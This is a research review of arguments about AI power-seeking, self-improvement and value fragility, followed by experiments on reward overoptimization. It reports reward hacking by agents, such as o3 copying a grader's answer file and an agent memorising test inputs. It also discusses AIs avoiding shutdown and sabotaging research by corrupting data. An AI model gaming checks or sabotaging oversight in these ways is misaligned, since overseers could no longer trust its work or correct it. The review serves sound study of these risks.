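The best reply to Thorstad is that people refrain from robbing banks because they care about other things, and an AI system might not care about those things. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent divides resources among regions of the universe. If it is indifferent to a region, it strips the region of resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. If it cares a little about the region, it still strips it when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. It need not desire power for its own sake to do this. Thorstad answers that the designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and would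 presumably make it care a lot.

The theorems can't settle this dispute, because they count possible goals without estimating how likely designers are to produce each one. Suppose designers succeed nine times in ten in building an agent that accepts shutdown, and otherwise give it a random goal. At the fork, the agent then avoids shutdown in 7.5 percent of cases. Adding more end states on the right can't raise that figure above 10 percent. The designers' failure rate matters far more, and estimating it requires evidence about training.

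The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If 30 such states replace shutdown, the best end state is in Dreamland 30 times in 33, so most goals favor entering it. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but objects that it relies on a claim about what agents value, not on counting alone. The objection is correct, but the claim is plausible. Developers train systems to get things done, so the resulting goals will probably distinguish more finely among finished tasks than among ways of being idle.

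Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also challenges the informal argument that training will produce goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Stuart Russell once imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumors to run trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. The exchange is a fair answer to stories in which a machine is too literal to understand the request, but it is weak evidence about what a system will do when it is struggling to finish a long task, since a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Incidents with deployed agents, described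 later, provide better evidence.

### When power predicts a choice

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. The model is a finite tree of choices and chance events. An agent's power depends on which lotteries it can obtain, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is random, with no outcome favored in advance.

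If one branch offers every lottery that another branch offers and some others, the agent is more likely to take the first. If the branch expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent takes it with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can usually still do nothing. So does free information, because the agent can ignore it.

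Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict all of these choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Branch 1 lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Branch 2 lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's goal | Expected utility of branch 1 | Expected utility of branch 2 |
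|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Achieve one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers branch 1, and one that is hard to please prefers branch 2, so an observer who doesn't know which kind it is can't say which branch it is more likely to take.

The prediction is much firmer when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could do better, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Whether an agent would gamble on getting it depends on the alternative. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. The agent needs a better than 90 percent chance of success if it expects 0.9 from leaving things as they are, but only a better than 10 percent chance if it expects 0.1. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts a good deal about systems with a realistic chance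 of gaining near-absolute power, but may predict little about systems among many rivals, where seeking power requires sacrifices and is risky.

One agent can have power without reducing another's. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group ordering pizza would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and accepts that they may predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less on this point than their conclusions suggest.

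### What growing capability adds

Better optimization does not by itself strengthen the tendency to go right at the fork. A perfect optimizer goes right for three goals in four, and so does a system that always seeks the worst end state. A system that picks an end state at random also goes right three times in four. A system that can't steer, and picks a path at random, goes right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare these last two systems to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

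Greater capability can increase the number of end states an agent can reach. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the left path leads to two end states and the right path to three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that will never find those actions has more power on the left, while one that can find them has more on the right. With uniform rewards, the agent's power at the start is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can reach three end states, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. If the outcomes that only a capable system can reach mostly require it to keep running or to control resources, then a larger share of goals will favor those means as capability grows.

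Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect by changing the reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure in other rooms had no effect. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, so changing the rewards can probably send it to other rooms.

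The theorems are suggestive, but they assume that choices are optimal or can be redirected toward different goals, and they don't show that trained systems approach either condition as they improve. A training method that can produce many different goals also gives designers a better chance of producing the one they want. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

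### Would a capable agent improve itself?

The classic argument for runaway self-improvement treats greater intelligence as another means to almost any goal, so a system that could improve itself would do so. Tarsney's model gives this argument some support, because better thinking extracts more information from the same evidence. But the model assumes that the agent is certain its goals will stay the same.

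Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a self-improving AI would face its own alignment problem, because it could not count on its successor to share its values. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal, which is how it makes them. It then trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more clips, but by its creator's standards it is wasting the metal, and it is powerful enough to take all of it. Using the same objective doesn't solve the problem, because what a system learns to value can differ from what its training rewarded. The AI would run the same risk if it retrained itself instead of building a separate successor.

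According to Salib, what happens next depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving AI, and aligning the improved system. Salib expects them to appear in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would then level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems. If alignment came before self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without delay, but that order would require alignment to be fairly easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

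One objection to Salib's argument is that AI systems may become able to improve AI before they become cautious about doing so. Salib replies that an agent can't deliberately improve itself without understanding that it has goals and that a stronger system might pursue different ones. This is persuasive for an agent that redesigns itself to serve its own goals, but not for a model that writes better training code because an engineer asked for it, which requires no awareness of its own goals. Salib excludes such tools from his definition of self-improvement, though he calls them a serious danger. They are enough for a company-wide self-improvement loop in which no model has to judge whether a successor would serve its goals. Salib's prediction of a plateau depends on AI systems having some influence over whether they are improved, so METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up doesn't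 refute it. The finding does show that the prediction may have little bearing on actual progress.

A cautious AI could also look for safer improvements, such as faster chips or copies that it deletes after each task. Salib warns that copies may become rivals if each values only its own output, and that even a large increase in speed could change a system's priorities. These risks seem smaller than those of retraining, so caution might slow self-improvement without stopping it.

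An agent may also recognize a danger and still not avoid it. Salib notes that people keep building more powerful AI even though they understand the risks, partly because they expect their competitors to continue. He thinks AI systems might cooperate better, since there may be few of them and they might be able to inspect each other's code. They might also stop people from building stronger AI by corrupting data or adding bugs to research code. But AI systems able to sabotage research this way would already have escaped human control.

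## Philosophical analysis: whether outcomes become extremely good or extremely bad

Many writers on AI risk expect that if an AI system gained control of most of the world's resources and used them to pursue its goal, the result would be either wonderful or worthless, with very little probability of anything in between. They argue that a powerful enough optimizer would bring the world close to the best possible state by the standard of its own goal. In their view, that state would be superb for people if the goal matched human values, but nearly worthless to them if the goal differed even slightly.

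The claim that outcomes become extremely good or extremely bad implies that middling outcomes are unlikely, but not which extreme is more likely. A 95 percent chance of a worthless future and a 5 percent chance of a superb one would fit the claim, and so would the reverse. The argument also requires that one optimizer, or several with the same goal, decide what happens nearly everywhere, an assumption its defenders often leave unstated.

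### How fragile is human value?

The usual source for the claim about slightly wrong goals is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system that shapes it inherits human morality in detail. In one example, a mind has nearly all human values but not the dislike of repetition, so it replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or loves anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

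Yudkowsky argues that most expected-utility maximizers would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile, then repeat the best thing they had found. In his view, intelligence alone would not make them see endless repetition as pointless, because the human appetite for novelty is a peculiar product of evolution. He also denies that the argument is prejudiced against strange minds, since he hopes for a galaxy full of alien beings with incomprehensible pursuits. Nate Soares takes the same position in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares would be thrilled by AI systems that cared about sentient beings everywhere, but doubts that anyone is on track to build them.

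In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that these are very specific kinds of slight difference. The kind of difference matters a great deal. Suppose people value happiness and freedom, 100 units of resources can be split between them, and the value of the result is the square root of the product of the two amounts. An even split gives the best result, 50. An optimizer that gets the proportions slightly wrong and splits the resources 60 to 40 still achieves about 49. But an optimizer that adds the two amounts, counting happiness very slightly more, spends all 100 units on happiness and achieves 0, because adding the amounts ignores people's need for both. Yudkowsky accepts part of this objection, writing that "not every single blow will shatter all value."

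Carlsmith also gives the most general argument for fragility. The right goal and a slightly wrong one may agree about familiar options, but that agreement can break down in the far larger space a strong optimizer searches. If a high score on the wrong goal carries no information about real value there, the expected value of the result is that of a random arrangement of matter, which is close to nothing. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. The Goodhart theorems described earlier provide part of that account. The agreement can break down when errors are heavy-tailed, but not when the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal and proxy are positively correlated.

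Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved that even a small error in an agent's values can be fatal. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the one valued at 0 makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with these values except that it rates the crash at 1. If the settings start out equally likely and the agent reweights them exponentially by its own ratings, the average value to people falls from 0.5 at optimization strength 0 to 0.26 at strength 10 and 0.006 at strength 50.

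Their theorem for finite worlds shows that if people consider no outcome perfect, misvaluing a single outcome can be enough to drive human value to its minimum. If people consider some outcomes perfect, the agent generally has to misvalue all of those and one more for this to happen. Twenty on-off switches have about a million settings, so a test that tolerates only one error in a million could still pass a catastrophic goal.

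Fatal errors can be possible without being likely. If the agent misvalues one of the four settings, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1, a strong optimizer causes the crash one time in 40, and people get 0.83 on average when the best possible is 0.9. Random errors become much more dangerous when there are many settings. If the agent gives random values to 1 percent of a million settings, it almost certainly values some of those 10,000 above 0.9, and it picks the setting it values most. If most settings lead to crashes, it will probably choose a crash. These examples assume random errors, but the errors that training produces may not be random.

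### Fragile for whom?

Value fragility doesn't settle how much people or AI systems would disagree after thinking their values through. Two people who disagree now may reach the same values on reflection, in which case neither need fear the other's ideal future. Carlsmith calls such convergence among humans a strong and so far undefended hypothesis. Without it, the argument for fragility counts against many people's values as well as those of AI systems. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of losing nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most everyday choices, but at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with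 bliss and negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty one.

Carlsmith nonetheless expects that many people's ideal futures would be much better than worthless by other people's standards. If he is right, the general argument is too broad, because whether a small difference in values ruins the future depends on which values differ.

Fragility can also be one-sided. Someone who only wants one copy of a poem to survive would be satisfied with a world that an AI had filled with copies, but a world with one copy would have almost no value by that AI's standards. Mild optimization may also do little harm where extreme optimization would do a lot. For example, an assistant with a slightly odd notion of honesty may behave just like an honest one until it searches through options that nobody anticipated.

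### The case for an all-or-nothing future

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls the conclusion of the all-or-nothing argument "Dichotomy". This is the claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value, and that nothing people do can move it outside those two clusters. "Value" here means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe.

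In a paper published by the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi examine Dichotomy because it would justify Bostrom's Maxipok principle. Under this principle, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which means premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If all the futures without such a catastrophe are about equally good, there is little else to work on. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defenses of Dichotomy and find all three inadequate.

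Bostrom has suggested that civilizations that are good enough would drift toward the best possible path. On this view, a civilization that reached 1 percent of the possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90 percent. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

A subtler version of this defense relies on wealth. Suppose a person's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what they spend on themselves plus a thousandth of what they spend on doing good. With 500 units, they spend everything on themselves. With a million, they spend 1,000 on themselves and the other 99.9 percent on doing good. People in a very rich civilization would therefore devote nearly all their resources to doing good, even if their moral preferences were faint. MacAskill and Assadi answer that other desires can also stay strong as people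 get richer. Some people may want to collect galaxies as a hobby or build endless temples to their god. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined desire for wealth has no limit either.

Another defense of Dichotomy is that value has an upper bound and most surviving civilizations would get near it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, and admit that intuition favors having it for certain over a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But this supports Dichotomy only if the bound is low enough for most futures to approach it and high enough that the present world is far below it. A bound on the value of the whole universe may also make little practical difference. If the universe already contains many civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly,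 and over such a small range value rises almost linearly with what humanity adds.

The remaining defense holds that the best use of resources is far better than nearly any other likely use, at least a thousand times better in MacAskill and Assadi's definition. A civilization would then either make the best thing or achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi warn against inferring this from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, which is weak evidence about the arrangements people are likely to choose. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is one.

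The evidence on whether experiences vary enormously is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the senses tend to respond to the logarithm of a stimulus, which suggests that experiences don't vary so enormously. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral decade, though this may only reflect a lack of imagination.

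### Shares and doubts

Dichotomy may be false even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other use, because different groups may control different shares. If groups that want the best use hold 30 percent of the resources, the future has about 30 percent of the possible value. MacAskill and Assadi think such a division could last, since star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack.

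The number of groups matters too. Suppose each group has an even chance of choosing the best use, independently of the others. A single group produces all or nothing. Two equal groups produce half the possible value half the time. With a hundred equal groups, the total lies between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times in 100, so nearly all the probability is in the middle, where under Dichotomy there would be almost none. The calculation doesn't apply if one technology or ideology makes all the groups choose alike.

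MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows which theory of value is correct or whether civilizations converge, and averaging an all-or-nothing distribution with a spread-out one gives a spread-out distribution. They acknowledge that if the best futures would be far better under the all-or-nothing theories than under the others, those theories could dominate the average, although such reasoning tends to make every decision depend on whichever theory posits the highest stakes. Uncertainty weakens Dichotomy less than division does, because someone who is 90 percent confident in it should still put about 90 percent of the probability near the two extremes.

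In comments on the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt defends a weaker version, because he finds the strong form implausible and doubts that Bostrom held it. He claims that most things that could permanently fix the future's course, and move it away from the best outcomes, would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. This allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't. The weaker version is more believable but hard to test, because nobody has a list of the ways the future's course could become fixed.

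The percentages also depend on how value is measured. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, the utopia of a hundred billion happy people on and around Earth is almost worthless compared with the best possible future, though most people would call it extremely good. Part of the expected gap between wonderful and worthless futures therefore comes from the choice of measure, and a future can fall in the lower cluster even if no one in it has cause for complaint.

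### Surviving and surviving well

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The action changes these to *P*′ and *K*′. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the change in expected value is

(*P*′ − *P*) × *K* + *P*′ × (*K*′ − *K*)

The left-hand term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the benefit of making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

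In their example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1 percent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, lowering the value of the future by 5 percent. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without this government, removing the risk adds 1 to expected value and the worse future subtracts 5. The government therefore reduces expected value from 99 to 95, yet following Maxipok would mean creating it. The two options would have equal expected value only if the extinction risk were 5 percent.

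Cotton-Barratt objects that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which a single bad case can't refute. He adds that MacAskill and Assadi haven't shown that people who followed other rules would do better. These points are a fair defense of Maxipok as practical advice. His earlier essay, *Beyond Maxipok*, proposed a second target, putting the world in a position to reflect well on what to do next, because a great outcome would almost certainly require it.

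The example assumes that a lasting 5 percent loss is possible, which a believer in Dichotomy would deny. MacAskill and Assadi argue that advanced AI could make such losses permanent. People die or change their minds, but an AI system enforcing a constitution could store copies of itself and check them against the original for as long as it had power.

### Worse than nothing

The worst outcome on the scale so far has been zero, the value of an empty universe, but the future could be worse than that. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the solar system's resources go toward sustaining enormous numbers of beings in excruciating pain.

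Most wrong goals wouldn't lead to vast suffering. A system whose goal is to solve chess positions needs computers and energy, but not pain. Suffering requires minds in particular states, so an optimizer that is indifferent to minds will rarely produce much of it on purpose, just as it will rarely produce much happiness. This is why people whose main concern is suffering find a universe of paperclips less alarming than Yudkowsky does. However, this argument is about most possible goals, and developers don't choose among those at random. They train systems on human concerns, which include suffering.

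Some goals are dangerous because they are close to the right one. If an error reverses the sign of a goal that describes human welfare in detail, the optimizer pursues the worst possible outcome as precisely as it would have pursued the best. (The section on experiments describes a small-scale error of this kind at OpenAI.) A system might also learn to keep as many people alive as possible, regardless of how well they live.

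Extremely bad outcomes could also come from malice. MacAskill and Assadi expect that some future actors will try to maximize what is good and that a much smaller number will try to maximize what is bad. Conflict could produce extremely bad outcomes even without malice. If one AI system cares about suffering and another doesn't, the indifferent one can threaten to cause suffering unless the other gives in, and it may carry out the threat to make later threats credible. Such threats work only against someone who cares about suffering, so building a system with good values gives its rivals a way to threaten it.

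Suffering can also be a by-product. Farmers don't keep animals to make them suffer, and an AI system could likewise run vast numbers of conscious programs because they were useful, even if the programs suffered. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* notes that if we extrapolate from the present welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals, it is unclear whether spreading life to other planets would be good.

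Even a small probability of such outcomes could matter, because there may be no limit to how bad they can get. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that a terrible future with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. If so, someone facing the smaller one should accept a gamble between the larger one and a painless end only if the chance of the painless end is above 90 percent. (The paper swaps the two probabilities in stating this condition.) They think utopias are different, since making a wonderful society ten times bigger doesn't seem to make it ten times better.

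If the value of a future has a low upper limit but no lower limit, the worst achievable future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. A one in 10²² chance of that future would then be enough to give human survival a negative expected value. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a reason to doubt that the upper limit is so low. It is also a reason to distrust any conclusion that depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm, since nobody can tell a chance of one in 10²² from one in 10³⁰.

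Their formula leaves out futures with negative value because it counts every catastrophe as zero. On a scale where a good future is worth 100, suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future worth −1,000. Making that future half as bad would raise expected value by 5, as much as the world government's authoritarian rule lowered it, without making catastrophe any less likely.

### Goals that leave room for others

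A powerful optimizer may leave the rest of the universe alone if its goal is satiable, meaning that limited resources are enough to achieve it fully. But if the goal has several parts, the optimizer can still consume everything even when most of them are satiable. Once those parts are fully achieved, all further resources go to the insatiable part, which is also why the rich person in the earlier example gave away 99.9 percent. An optimizer with a satiable goal may also keep acquiring resources to become a little more certain that it has succeeded.

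An optimizer could also put some weight on what people want, but how much people get would depend on the form of its goal as well as on the weight. Suppose a system gives its own project a weight of 99 percent and human wishes 1 percent. If it maximizes the sum of each weight times the resources used, it devotes nothing to human wishes, because each unit of resources adds more to the sum when used for the project. If it multiplies each weight by the logarithm of the resources instead, it devotes exactly 1 percent of them to human wishes.

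One percent of 10²² star systems is 10²⁰, which would be more than enough for the utopia of a hundred billion people. But someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would regard it as a loss of 99 percent. A small share for humanity is therefore close to the best outcome by some human standards and a catastrophe by others, which is another way for the future to be neither extremely good nor extremely bad.

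Competition between several optimizers doesn't guarantee people any share of the resources. If one AI system fills half the universe with chess computers and another fills the other half with digits of pi, people are no better off than if either had taken it all. Competition helps if at least one competitor has goals that match people's, or if the balance of power preserves laws that protect the weak. Most individuals today have very little power compared with everyone else combined, yet they keep their homes and savings because most of those who could take them accept laws and moral norms against it. It is unclear whether AI systems would keep to such an arrangement once they no longer needed anything from people. That may depend on how credible promises between people and AI systems can become before then.

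### When a rival can start first

Someone who fears a terrible outcome may still start recursive self-improvement because a rival might do so anyway. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the choice as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. Each process that either of them starts causes both players an expected damage of *r*. The table shows the payoffs to one player:

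| Risk | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = ¼ | ½ | ¾ | −¼ | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = ¾ | −½ | ¼ | −¾ | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 1½ | −2 | −½ | −1½ | 0 |
| Second process adds no risk, *r* = 1½ | −½ | −½ | −1½ | 0 |

If the risks are additive, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so a self-interested player starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each is worse off than if neither had whenever *r* is above ½. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ½ and 1. When *r* is above 1, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so even a player who cares nothing about the other has reason not to start.

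The last row describes a danger that is either present or absent for everyone, for example if any such process would end humanity or none would. Holding back is better if the rival hasn't started, but if the rival has, holding back gives up the benefit without preventing any harm. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both start and one where neither does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but once one does, the other might as well too. They might end up in this situation because they have always lit small candles and have kept the habit now that the shops sell only large ones.

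Conitzer expects the truth to lie between full addition and no addition. With *r* at 1½, both outcomes remain stable as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first. Each side in the flammable house then wants to comply with an agreement if it is confident that the other will, so inspections that provide this confidence could be enough. An agreement in a Prisoner's Dilemma needs penalties, because each side gains by cheating even if it is sure that the other will comply.

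The obstacle is that nobody knows *r*. Because *r* is an average, it also doesn't show how the possible losses are distributed. An expected damage of 1½ could be a moderate loss that is certain or a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 1.5 million. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because the participants had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, and some pictured AI that builds its own factories and robots. Others pictured AI that acts for reasons people could not understand, just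 as a dog could not advise its owner on which country to move to.

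## Experiments that raise optimization pressure or model capability

Researchers have tested the effects of strong optimization on real AI systems in two ways. Some experiments keep the proxy goal fixed and optimize it harder, and others give the same task to models of different ability. Results from one design don't carry over to the other, because a more capable model may be better at both understanding the real goal and exploiting the proxy.

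### Real reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI reported the founding experiment on a fixed target in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as their measure of real quality. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

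The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the average gain in gold reward:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* reflects how much optimization helps at first, and *β* reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws and gains 1.25 standard deviations of gold reward. The gain disappears at about 200 billion draws. The decline is slower with reinforcement learning, where the gain disappears at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-*n*.

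Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold scores. A KL penalty had no effect beyond that of stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize.

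In the simplest model of proxy error, errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, so more selection always helps. The fall in gold reward rules this model out. A similar fall occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

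More feedback raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40 percent. (For the smallest proxy, the data fit the plain logarithm almost equally well, but they clearly rule out growth with the square root of the number of comparisons.) According to the paper's theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, a system that makes a thousand times as many attempts needs at least about a thousand times as many comparisons to benefit fully from the extra attempts.

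All these experiments used an AI model as the final judge, so they can't show what people would think of the most heavily optimized answers. The best-of-*n* tests also stopped at 60,000 draws, or an average of 16.7 bits of optimizing power by the earlier formula (log₂ *n* + 0.83).

### Training toward the worst-rated text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an accident at OpenAI that reversed a model's training target. Researchers were using people's ratings to train a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while being optimized for low ratings.

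The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers described the result as "maximally bad output". They were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

In the earlier example of exponential reweighting, the bug corresponds to changing the strength *b* from 3 to −3, which gives the worst of the four outcomes the 95 percent chance that the best one had. The ratings showed what people disliked as precisely as what they liked, so they were just as useful for finding the worst text, and the KL penalty made the result worse by keeping that text fluent.

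The accident shows that training can optimize a model toward the wrong end of a human rating scale, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens. The damage was also small and easy to see. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop the training, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line by pulling a cord.

### Do more capable models exploit a target more?

Gao and colleagues also optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model performed better overall and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A weak grader checked their answers to medical questions against a list of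 criteria. A separate panel of graders rated the larger models higher. But during training, the share of the weak grader's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three models.

In coding, stronger models come closer to the real goal. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features but never saw a second set that used several features together. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. They did worse on the hidden tests. This gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero, and it grew with the size of the project. Giving agents more steps to improve their code did not reliably close it, and the worst cases often got worse.

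This gap measures how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the code. Zhao and colleagues call it reward hacking, which is only partly right. One agent did produce a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorized the test inputs, but an agent that honestly builds every feature and fails to make them work together leaves the same kind of gap. We therefore can't tell from the gap how often agents cheat.

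Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured cheating more directly by recording which files agents read and changed. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including these four:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
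|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but o3 cheated far more. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on example answers. The training method therefore seems to matter more here than ability, though the two DeepSeek models' later training also differed in other ways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, warns against inferring an effect of model size from exploit rates across different models, because training, prompts and tasks also vary.

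The hard tasks in Thaman's benchmark required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts, and every model cheated more on them. Thaman's explanation is that agents cheat when cheating is easier than doing the work. This can also reconcile two findings about model size that seem to conflict. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found cheating only in models above a certain size, and those models could also predict what a flawed evaluator would accept. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models cheated less, though the lowest rate was still 11.9 percent. As models become more capable, they may first become able to find the shortcut and later become able to do the task without it.

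If this explanation is right, falling exploit rates on a fixed set of tasks are a poor guide to how self-improving AI will behave, because people will give more capable systems harder work. Better-protected tests can reduce exploits. When Thaman restricted file access and secured the grading, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of tasks solved barely changed.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gives another reason for caution about trends in small models. Suppose that for a model of size *N*, correcting false answers takes 100 × √*N* units of effort and correcting deception takes *N*^1.5. At *N* = 1, false answers take 100 units and deception takes 1, so total effort among small models seems to grow roughly with the square root of size. At *N* = 10,000, deception takes a million units, 100 times as much as false answers. In Canale's tests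 on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, while the effort needed to correct risky stated preferences rose roughly with the square root of size. Both trends became steeper among the larger models.

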